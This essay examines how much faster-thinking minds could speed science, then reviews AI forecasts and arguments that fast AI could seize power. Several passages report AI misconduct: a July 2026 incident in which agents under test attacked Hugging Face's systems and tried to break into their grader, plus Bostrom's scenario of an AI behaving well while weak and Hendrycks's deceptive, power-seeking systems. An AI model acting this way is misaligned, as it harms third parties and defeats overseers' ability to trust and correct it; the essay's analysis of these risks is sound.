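For a mind sped up 1,000 times, a one-week experiment lasts about 19 subjective years. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern approached the problem through a room in the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* where a year passes for every day outside. The door opens once a day, and nothing can enter or leave at any other time.

Gwern found surprisingly few uses for the room. A broken hard drive could ruin a researcher's year, and no colleague could warn the people inside that their work was leading nowhere. They would also age, so someone who came out a few weeks later with a dozen doctorates would have spent the best years of their life in what amounts to a prison. He thought the room would appeal mainly to people in a race, such as a hedge fund that wanted a year's research before its rivals could react. Pure mathematicians might benefit, but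 he doubted that their work was urgent enough to justify using it. Researchers inside could not run a drug trial on patients outside.

An emulation avoids most of these problems. It doesn't age, it can send messages at any time, and it can use the outside world's power stations and chip factories. While it waits for a reply, it can work on something else or slow itself down to normal speed. Slowing down would make the 19-year wait feel like a week, though the results would come no sooner. Gwern suspects that people who see little value in speed are picturing a mind shut in the room, and he is probably right about some of them.

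But the room has one advantage over an emulation because everything in it speeds up, including wine, cheese and laboratory animals. Gwern suggested using it to study ageing in monkeys at one year per day. An emulated biologist would have to watch the monkeys age at the usual rate.

Computers would also seem slow to a fast mind. To a mind sped up 1,000 times, a 3-gigahertz processor would appear to run at 3 megahertz, about the speed of a home computer in the early 1980s. Einstein would hardly be affected because he worked with pencil and paper, but a modern physicist would have to wait for much of the computing. Using more computers shortens the wait when the calculation can be split into parts that run at the same time.

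Simulations might still replace some slow experiments, but Kelly doubted they could replace many. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argued that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and that people have to test it against the real thing at the real thing's pace. This is right, but leaving things out is often harmless. Astronomers can calculate where the planets will be in a thousand years without simulating the weather on Jupiter. They know they can ignore the weather because they have checked their calculations against centuries of observations. Biologists know much less about what they can safely leave out of a cell.

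A fast mind that also wrote one book per subjective year would finish one every 8 hours and 46 minutes. Someone who needed five hours to read each book would have to read for nearly fourteen hours a day to keep up. As machines get faster, the human part of a joint project comes to take up almost all of its time. Gwern pointed out that this gives the owners a reason to replace the people, even with a machine that does their part only slightly better. In Aaronson's scenario, the first people replaced would presumably be the human physicists who run the emulation's experiments, if anyone could build robots to do their work.

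### Doing without some experiments

Amdahl's law treats f as fixed, but a scientist with plenty of time to think can use some of that time to reduce the waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect experiments to hold back fast minds much less than people assume. A fast mind might realise that earlier data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might run many unreliable tests at once instead of one reliable test, or combine several experiments and do the harder analysis afterwards. It might design a single bacterium that makes all the drugs instead of ordering them one at a time. It might even skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

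These are sensible ways to save time by thinking more, and human scientists already use most of them. How much time they save depends on why the experiments are slow. Running tests side by side helps a lot when there are a thousand to do, but it doesn't shorten a test in which patients have to take a drug for five years.

If Anyone Builds It cites the Human Genome Project as evidence that clever people can remove such bottlenecks. Its planners allowed fifteen years and $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. That was only about 15% faster than planned, but the scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. A team that had those methods at the start could have finished much sooner.

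Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers test constantly because testing takes little effort, while engineers plan a probe far more carefully because they have to get it right before launch. This is a good example of thought replacing trial and error, but a weaker example of doing without experiments, since those engineers also test their parts extensively on the ground.

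### Special relativity forty years early

The fast mind would save the most time if it could find its theory in data that other people had already collected. Special relativity is a promising case. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electricity, magnetism and light in 1865, forty years before Einstein's paper. His equations give light a fixed speed, c, and contain no term for the speed of the source or the observer.

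Suppose that the same equations hold for everyone who moves at a steady speed. Then everyone must measure the same value of c, and some of Einstein's strangest results follow from school geometry. Imagine a clock that ticks whenever a pulse of light crosses from one mirror to another. For someone travelling with the clock, each crossing takes a time t₀, so the mirrors are ct₀ apart. Someone who sees the clock fly past at speed v, at right angles to the pulse's path between the mirrors, sees the pulse follow a longer, slanting path, which takes a time t. By Pythagoras' theorem,

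(ct)² = (ct₀)² + (vt)²

t = t₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

So a moving clock runs slow, and at 87% of the speed of light it runs at half its normal rate. The argument uses nothing that physicists learned after 1865. According to John Norton's *history of special relativity*, once Maxwell's electrodynamics was in place, little could have stopped something like special relativity from emerging. In a lecture to mathematicians, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1972) used the forty-year delay as an example of a missed opportunity, arguing that both fields had suffered because mathematicians and physicists did not listen to each other. At Aaronson's factor, those forty years would take about two weeks.

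But physicists in 1865 had a good reason not to make the supposition. They thought of light as a wave in a substance called the ether, and took c to be its speed relative to that substance. Wolfram Science's *Some Historical Notes* explains that, on that reading, Maxwell's equations seemed to imply that motion through the ether should have a measurable effect. Albert Michelson looked for the effect in 1881, and again with Edward Morley in 1887, and did not find it. A fast thinker in 1865 could have written down special relativity, but would not have had Michelson's result to help choose between it and the ether theory.

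Einstein may not have needed that result. The physicist Michael Nielsen told Dwarkesh Patel in an April 2026 interview that Einstein was later unsure whether he had known of the 1887 paper, and that the paper did not decide the matter for him. Physicists also came to prefer Einstein's theory long before some of the clearest evidence for it arrived. Around 1940, they measured how many muons, short-lived particles produced by cosmic rays, survive the journey down through the atmosphere, and found more than there would be if moving clocks kept normal time. Astronomers accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun well before 1838, when someone first measured the tiny yearly shift in a star's position that this motion causes.

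So scientists can often choose well between theories without waiting for a decisive experiment, though not all of them do. Hendrik Lorentz had worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity before Einstein, and Henri Poincaré had most of the ideas, yet Nielsen says that they and Michelson never fully accepted Einstein's view. He suspects that they knew too much about the older theory to let go of it. If so, a sped-up Lorentz might have spent his extra centuries improving the ether theory.

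### General relativity before the eclipse

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein arrived at general relativity with almost no data that pointed beyond Newton's theory. The exception was Mercury's orbit, which he used only to check his answer. According to Yudkowsky, Einstein worked instead from features that the known laws of physics had in common. For example, no experiment in a closed room reveals how fast the room is moving if its speed is steady. Einstein guessed that the law of gravity would share these features. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein was still learning from data, but used it more effectively than other people.

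Aaronson pointed out in the comments that Mercury's motion had also helped turn Einstein against his draft theory, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. This doesn't weaken the case for the emulation, because astronomers had measured that motion long before 1904. Einstein could work without doing his own experiments because other people had spent two centuries making the measurements he needed. He also relied on the fact that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, which Newton had confirmed to about one part in a thousand and later experimenters had confirmed far more precisely.

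Einstein's success is also a biased sample, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, because we remember the scientists who reasoned from very little evidence and turned out to be right. One commenter asked what share of the people who tried Einstein's method had succeeded. Nobody knows, but Einstein himself failed when he tried it again with his unified theory.

In May 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light about as much as general relativity predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting for this test did not delay any real scientific progress, because careful thinkers could already tell from Mercury's orbit that the theory was right. The orbit was strong evidence, since the theory has no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to fit it.

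They put the wait at eight years, but Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, only three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he had published an earlier prediction that gravity would bend starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, a little under half the correct value of 1.75. A commenter on *Einstein's Speed* points out that every expedition that tried to test the earlier figure failed by chance. Rain spoiled one in 1912, and the First World War stopped another in 1914. If either had succeeded, its results would have contradicted Einstein's prediction. He found the right figure by developing his theory, without new data, which supports Yudkowsky, but for four years his best theoretical prediction was wrong by a factor of about two.

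A sped-up Einstein might have corrected the mistake within a day or two. It would then have had to wait for a total solar eclipse to test the correction. These happen somewhere on Earth about every eighteen months, or 1,500 subjective years. Yudkowsky and Soares mention quicker tests, such as comparing a clock on a satellite with one on the ground. Relativity makes a GPS satellite's clock gain about 38 microseconds a day, so a good atomic clock would show the effect within hours. They specify that the satellite test is for a civilisation that already has space flight, which nobody had in 1904.

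### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's most extreme claim about learning from little data appears in a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In the story, the average human IQ is 140, and one day the stars begin to flicker in code, at one bit a second. The first message contains about 4.2 million bits and takes seven weeks to arrive, and others follow at ten-year intervals. From these messages, people work out that the senders live in a universe with five dimensions of space, and they eventually learn much of its physics. They then trick the aliens into mixing proteins that build nanomachines for them. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

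That ratio is a speed-up of about 60 billion. At Aaronson's factor, three days would give the humans eight years, and they would still be studying the first message at the end of them.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information available to him. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis. The argument depends on how much information a picture can hold. On average, one bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so n bits can in principle pick out one theory from 2ⁿ equally likely ones. A theory that took 1,000 bits to write down would need about 1,000 well-chosen bits of evidence, and a photograph contains millions of bits.

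A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits would contain no information about gravity. The reasoner might infer from a few frames that objects exist, that they have three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating steadily. After that, each new frame would mostly repeat the previous one.

To learn Newton's law of gravity, the reasoner would have to notice that objects attract each other. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. The force between them is

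F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the mass gives each apple an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is about ten times too small, which does not affect his conclusion.) In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres, or roughly a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre. With no other forces acting on them, the apples would take about 1.2 days to meet. A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls it. As titotal says, nobody does an experiment to measure such a force by accident. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, he needed a heavy lead ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

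The video would also fit many other theories. The ground might push or pull on everything near it, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The true explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture. And the reasoner could not be sure the apple was real. titotal illustrated his article with an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained no theory of relativity.

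titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would think these theories fairly likely, and against that claim his case is convincing. Yudkowsky's words also allow a weaker reading, in which general relativity is merely on the list. The spaceship even gives that reading some support, since Einstein started from the idea that gravity feels the same as acceleration. But a long enough list of equations will contain general relativity whether or not anyone has seen an apple. To act on the theory, the reasoner would need a reason to prefer it to the others, and a webcam could not provide one.

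The sped-up Einstein is in a much better position, because it starts with everything physicists had measured by 1904. The useful question for Aaronson's purposes is how many other discoveries could be made from data that people already have.

### From mathematics to drug trials

Mathematics comes closest to pure thought. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993. A referee then found a gap, which took Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor another year to repair. At 1,000 times the speed, those eight years of work would take about three days. Human referees would take longer than that, but a fast mathematician could check the work with fast colleagues or a proof-checking program instead.

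How far theoretical physicists can get without new experiments depends on the evidence they already have. Einstein had unexplained results to work on in 1904, but theorists who want to go beyond the Standard Model today have far fewer. Peter Higgs and others proposed the particle now called the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012. For theorists who think a thousand times faster, that 48-year wait would have been equivalent to 48,000 years. They could have designed the collider sooner, but construction crews would still have had to dig a 27-kilometre tunnel and install thousands of magnets in it.

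Medicine has some of the longest unavoidable waits. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, in December, and most of that time went on manufacturing and trials. Designing it a thousand times faster would have saved two days. This example slightly understates how much time fast minds could save, because the design rested on years of earlier research that they could have done more quickly. Better thinking can also shorten a trial by producing a drug with a larger effect, which takes fewer patients and less time to detect. But showing that a drug is safe to take for ten years still requires people to take it for ten years.

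Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and trained as a biophysicist, tried to describe such limits in general in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed the economist's habit of asking how much one more unit of something adds when other things are scarce, and listed five factors that can limit the returns to intelligence:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people all take time to do things.
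- **The need for data.** Particle physicists are already very clever, and more cleverness may not help much without new measurements.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however well they think.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, trial rules and habits slow down even technologies that work.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for instance.

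Amodei expected intelligence to find ways round most of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory experiments that replace slower ones in animals. Only the physical laws would stay fixed. He also argued that biologists could have made many discoveries years earlier. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. An idea may have been the main thing missing for some of that time, as with special relativity.

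He predicted that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, about ten times the usual pace. His estimate assumes millions of copies of a system that works 10 to 100 times faster than people, so it doesn't depend on speed alone. If the tenfold gain came only from speed, Amdahl's law would imply that about a tenth of the work in biology has to wait for the outside world. A decade of work would then take thirteen months at 100 times human speed and twelve months at 1,000 times.

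## How do AI forecasts and warnings of catastrophe use fast minds?

Aaronson needed only one fast mind to argue that superintelligence is possible. A forecaster has to say how many such minds there will be, how fast they will think and how much sooner the work will get done. Most forecasters also replace Einstein with large numbers of AI systems, usually thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed instead of 1,000.

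### What the forecasts assume

Robin Hanson, the economist who objected to Yudkowsky's halving series, still used fast brain emulations in his own forecast, *The Age of Em* (2016). In his scenario, engineers learn to scan and run human brains before anyone builds human-level AI by another route. A typical emulation thinks about a thousand times faster than a person. Copies are so cheap that wages fall almost to the cost of running an emulation, and most workers are short-lived copies made for a single task. Biological humans live on their investments. The economy doubles about once a month, and the whole era may last only a year or two.

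The monthly doubling, which the economist Bryan Caplan called the book's "single craziest claim", is modest in the emulations' subjective time. Emulations that think 1,000 times as fast as humans would experience a month as 83 years. The present world economy doubles in roughly twenty years, so their economy would seem to them to grow about a quarter as fast as ours. In calendar time it would grow about 240 times as fast, so Hanson forecasts a much smaller gain in growth than in thinking speed.

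The fast minds in Dario Amodei's forecast are AI models, probably similar in form to today's language models. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he described what he calls powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the full definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Each genius would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. A company could run millions of them at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size he expected by about 2027. Amodei asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that 50 million such geniuses have appeared somewhere. He wrote that AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than people, but he gave his imaginary country only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. The lower figure may allow for time spent waiting.

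The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In March 2027, an invented company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a programming system, which the authors treat as equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of a successor that does AI research better than any human and thinks about 50 times faster, so each copy does about a year's worth of human thinking every week.

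The authors have changed their dates several times since. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that events were running somewhat behind the scenario and that his own guess was around 2030. In December the group released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier one had. In April 2026 they moved their estimates earlier again. These revisions changed when they expect AI systems to take over the research, but their explanation of what happens next has stayed much the same.

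| Forecast | Speed-up factor | Number of minds | Assumed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's emulations | about 1,000 | more than there are living people | The economy doubles every month |
| Amodei's powerful AI | 10 to 100 | millions | Biology advances about ten times faster |
| AI 2027, March | 30 | equal to 50,000 top programmers | AI algorithms improve 4 times faster |
| AI 2027, September | 50 | 300,000 | AI algorithms improve 50 times faster |

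### One fast mind or a thousand slow ones

As far as arithmetic goes, a computer that can run one mind at 1,000 times human speed can also run 1,000 minds at normal speed. The single fast mind is usually worth more. A thousand physicists could not have found general relativity in three and a half days, because Einstein's later steps depended on his earlier ones, and because many of the thousand would have had the same ideas. A simple formula allows for this:

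effort = speed × copies^λ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the work divides. If λ is 1, sharing the work out loses nothing, and if it is 0, extra people add nothing.

| λ | Effort of 1,000 minds at normal speed | Minds needed to match one at 1,000 times speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 251 | about 5,600 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 million |
| 0.3 | 8 | 10 billion |

Nobody has measured λ for theoretical physics. It must vary a great deal between problems, because testing a long list of chemicals divides almost perfectly among parallel workers, while a single long proof hardly divides at all.

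So owners would choose faster minds over more copies if they could. But the memory and wiring limits that restrict an emulation's speed also apply to language models, while extra copies need only extra chips. This is probably why the recent forecasts have so many minds running at moderate speeds.

The size of this loss depends on the subject. Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are independent of each other. If so, many copies can look for them side by side, and λ is fairly high for biology as a whole. Some discoveries still have to wait for earlier ones, and experiments need several rounds however many researchers there are. He is therefore open to the idea that powerful AI could deliver a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical that it could deliver a hundred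 years in one. A thousand years in ten is the same average pace as a hundred in one, but a single year leaves time for very few rounds of experiments, and extra copies can't add more.

The same formula shows how cautious *AI 2027*'s assumptions are about how much progress extra effort produces. Suppose λ is 0.5 and an ordinary AI company has 4,000 researchers. Their effort is √4,000, or about 63. In September, OpenBrain's 300,000 copies put in 50 × √300,000, or about 27,000, which is more than 400 times as much, but algorithms improve only 50 times faster. In March, the effort is about 106 times the ordinary company's, but progress is only 4 times faster. The March systems are superb programmers, but research also takes time for other reasons, and they do not yet match people's judgement about which experiments to run. By September, the main limit is the supply of chips.

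### Waiting for the chips

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. A training run uses the same number of chip-hours however fast the person who ordered it thinks. So computing power limits AI research just as eclipses and clinical trials limit other sciences. Under Amdahl's law, the time these runs take limits the overall speedup from faster thinking.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, and Eli Lifland suggest thinking about the size of this limit by imagining three companies that each use 10 million chip-years of computing.

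| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | typical for a leading AI company | like such a company after rapid hiring | all as good as the world's best 100 |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than humans. It has 10 million chips for a year, but to its researchers the year feels like fifty years and the chips seem to run at a fiftieth of their actual speed.

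Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. It has an enormous number of chips, but its staff have only a week, which is barely enough to design one round of experiments, let alone learn from it. If so, thinking time matters as well as chips. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that AutomatedCorp should then do far better than NormalCorp, unless extra thinking happens to stop being useful at exactly the level human companies already have.

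The argument is good against the claim that only chips matter, but it doesn't show that the gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is as large as the loss from NormalCorp to SlowCorp. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. An air force that loses nearly all its pilots is in serious trouble too, but it doesn't follow that fifty times as many pilots would make it fifty times stronger.

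Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour L and computing power K matter equally at the start, the pace of research is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is below 1, the pace has a ceiling no matter how much labour the company adds. In the table, computing power is fixed and the pace starts at 1.

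| σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 330 | none |

A small change in σ therefore determines whether a vast automated workforce doubles the pace of research or multiplies it by hundreds. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gave 2.58, the last row of the table. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate dropped to about zero, which means that extra labour doesn't speed up research without extra chips. Four companies over ten years is very little data, and none of them had tried to do research with a thousand times the usual labour.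 At present there isn't enough evidence to tell which forecast is right.

The value of σ also determines whether AI systems that improve AI could start a runaway process. Yudkowsky's halving series relied on faster hardware, but software progress might accelerate itself without new chips, because a better program lets the same chips run more or cleverer researchers. With σ at 0.71, however, the pace could never reach six times the original, and it would later slow down if each advance were harder to find than the last. The pace can exceed this limit only if better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. They often do, since a more efficient method trains the same test model with less computing power. But researchers may then need to test on larger models, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ in whether they assume this.

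The talk *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* attributes about half of recent AI progress to software and the rest to greater computing power. It suggests that fully automating AI research might make software progress ten times faster. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, overall progress would then be 5.5 times as fast (½ × 10 + ½). The talk lists other possible obstacles, such as the need to train each new model from scratch, and finds none of them decisive. That seems a fair summary, given that a factor of 2 and a factor of 300 both have some support.

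In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said that full self-improvement had not been reached and was not inevitable.

### Acting before people can respond

The same forecasts lead to warnings that if a machine can do a year's planning in a week, it may finish something terrible before anyone has decided how to respond.

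Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence*. He considered how long an AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it took decades, people could pass laws, train experts and try again after mistakes. If it took minutes, hours or days, they could rely only on what they had already prepared. The first project to build such an AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world. He also argued that an AI with harmful aims would have good reason to behave well while it was weak, so people might see no warning before it was strong.

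Bostrom's argument is mostly about how fast an AI improves. This is easy to confuse with how fast it thinks, but an AI that thinks quickly doesn't necessarily improve quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared AI and governments to the hobbits and Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He was describing the pace of AI development, though the comparison also fits a fast mind talking to a slow one. He wrote that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses.

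In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) writes that computer chips run between a million and a billion times faster than neurons. Taking the lower figure, he calculates that a machine would have the equivalent of 11 days for every second it took to decide what to say. He says people would find such a machine nearly impossible to beat at Go or in a tough negotiation.

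Yudkowsky and Soares use a smaller number. In If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* they note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if the work of one neural pulse took a thousand switches in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

They say this figure does not estimate what it would take to fully simulate a neuron. It also leaves out wiring and memory delays. Hendrycks's figure leaves out even more, because it treats a chip's speed as the speed of thought.

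| Speed-up factor | Time to think during one second | Time to think during one week | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 weeks | Amodei's lower figure |
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2 years | Amodei's upper figure |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 19 years | Aaronson, Hanson |
| 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 190 years | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| 1,000,000 | 11½ days | 19,000 years | Hendrycks |

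The danger doesn't depend on the larger factors in the lower rows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test. According to OpenAI's report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Even at a factor of 10, the week after the attack ended would give an agent the equivalent of ten weeks to cover its tracks or look for its next target. Most of the delay came from people having to notice the attack and find out where it had come from, not from how fast the agents thought.

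### What a fast mind would also need

Speed alone would not make the emulated Einstein dangerous. He would want to do physics, and he would probably use his extra time to write about world peace. A writer who predicts that a fast mind will cause a catastrophe must also assume, at least, that its aims conflict with people's and that it has some means of acting on the world.

Amodei makes this separation clearly. He thinks his country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world "if for some reason it chose to do so", and he says the key question is whether it would. He argues that the geniuses would have no bodies but could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design robots. They could also ask people to do things, since plenty of people already work for someone they have never met.

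The writers give different reasons to expect harmful aims. Bostrom argues that a machine can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, and that most goals are easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them in detail, so the systems end up with goals nobody intended, very few of which are compatible with human survival.

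Hendrycks's argument relies on competition. He writes that natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between generations, and different rates of spread, and that AI systems meet all three conditions. He asks readers to imagine that some firms tell their systems never to break the law and others tell them not to get caught. The second group has more options and will tend to earn more, so other firms will copy it. Over time, deceptive and power-seeking systems would spread even if no one set out to build them. This could happen quickly, because Hendrycks expects many generations of AI to pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime.

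That last step is doubtful. In Hendrycks's account, firms and armies do the selecting, at least at first, and they need months to find out which system makes more money. Producing a thousand versions doesn't amount to a thousand generations of selection if nobody has tried them out in the world. Evolution could run at machine speed only after AI systems had taken over the selecting, and by then people would have lost much of their control.

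Amodei rejects the claim that training must make AI systems seek power. He thinks it mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that people who don't work with these systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out wrong. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of human-like motives from their training text, rather than a single goal they pursue relentlessly. This doesn't reassure him much, because a model might still imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, take a moral idea to a horrific extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. He considers such failures a real risk, though neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles.

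A fast mind also needs time in the outside world. In the story at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an escaped AI relies on money, hired people and laboratories for a long while before it can do without humans. The limits on experiments apply to weapons as much as to medicines. Speed helps most when an AI can carry out its whole plan on computers, as in a cyberattack, and least when the plan requires someone to build a factory.

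### Pinker on domination, and Aaronson's reply

Pinker thought such fears came from a confused idea of intelligence. In his answer to Aaronson, he wrote that people who extrapolate from humans imagine an intelligent tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination". He also mocked the standard scenario in which someone gives an AI a single, absurdly general goal, such as curing cancer, and theorists worry about the collateral damage. He thought that a system gets its goals from its builders, and that people desire power because of natural selection. He expected an AI system to be a tool for a particular job. It might put people out of work, sort them unfairly or help someone deceive them, and each danger would need its own remedy, as falls, fires and drownings do.

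Aaronson replied that an AI would not have to enjoy domination. It would need only a vision of the world that differed from ours and the power to bring it about. He wrote that humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, in most cases because the animals were in the way, not because humans wished to dominate them. John Lawrence Aspden made the same point about a pure altruist who wanted to end world poverty. The altruist would find this much easier as unchallengeable dictator of the world, even without caring at all about being dictator.

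Aaronson also doubted that every AI system would stay narrow, because the future is long and only one organisation has to build an AI with an open-ended goal and let it loose. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, thought that a company would sooner or later do this by telling a powerful system to raise the company's share price. Even if Pinker were right and every system kept to a narrow task, Aaronson still expected trouble. Machines might outdo the best people at every well-defined task, from proving theorems to writing popular science books, and people would then live in something like a giant preschool or retirement home run by AI. He would choose that over slavery or extinction, but thought the prospect was reason enough to study how to keep AI systems within rules.

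Pinker is right that speed gives a machine no new desires, so a warning that a fast machine will seek power needs a further argument. His picture of AI as separate tools now looks less convincing. Nobody had given the agents that attacked Hugging Face an absurdly general goal; they were supposed to do well in a test of their hacking skills. Amodei says that they attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The incident is evidence of how a narrow goal can go wrong, but it did little economic damage, so it isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

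### Intelligence, power and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the property to worry about is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence is only one source of it. People today are not innately smarter than their ancestors of several thousand years ago, but tools, knowledge and institutions have made them vastly more powerful. An intelligent machine therefore gains power only as people give it access to those things, which they can refuse to do.

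Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to hand power over to AI slowly. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings, machines and work, not just replace the steam engine. They think AI will likewise spread through the economy over decades, most slowly in dangerous jobs, where customers, insurers and regulators demand proof that a system works. In the meantime, owners can limit what each system can access, record what it does and install devices that shut it off.

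Such a device doesn't have to be intelligent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes, too fast for any committee to respond. An important futures contract stopped falling after an exchange's computers automatically halted trading in it for five seconds. A simple rule that acts at machine speed can restrain fast programs if its designers foresaw the kind of trouble and the programs aren't trying to get round it. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that the second condition holds.

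The distinction between intelligence and power usefully corrects Aaronson's picture of fast minds that quickly dominate everyone else. Slow adoption is a less comforting answer to the warnings. Hospitals and factories may take decades to adopt AI, but AI companies use their own systems long before anyone else does, and a dangerous system would start there. Amodei reported in January 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their programming to AI. An attacker also doesn't have to wait for a cautious industry to adopt AI, since most of the world's banks and power companies are already connected to the internet. Joshua Zelinsky, commenting under the debate, observed that an AI could do enormous harm without being able to write novels or judge politics well.

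### A speed limit

If AI advances faster than people can respond, governments could slow it down. Amodei opposed this idea when others proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. By September 2026 he supported it. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to study what goes wrong in existing models.

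Amodei added details at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that his proposals for legislation included possibly making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

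Anthropic also promised to wait unilaterally, but for only 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought this almost worthless. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

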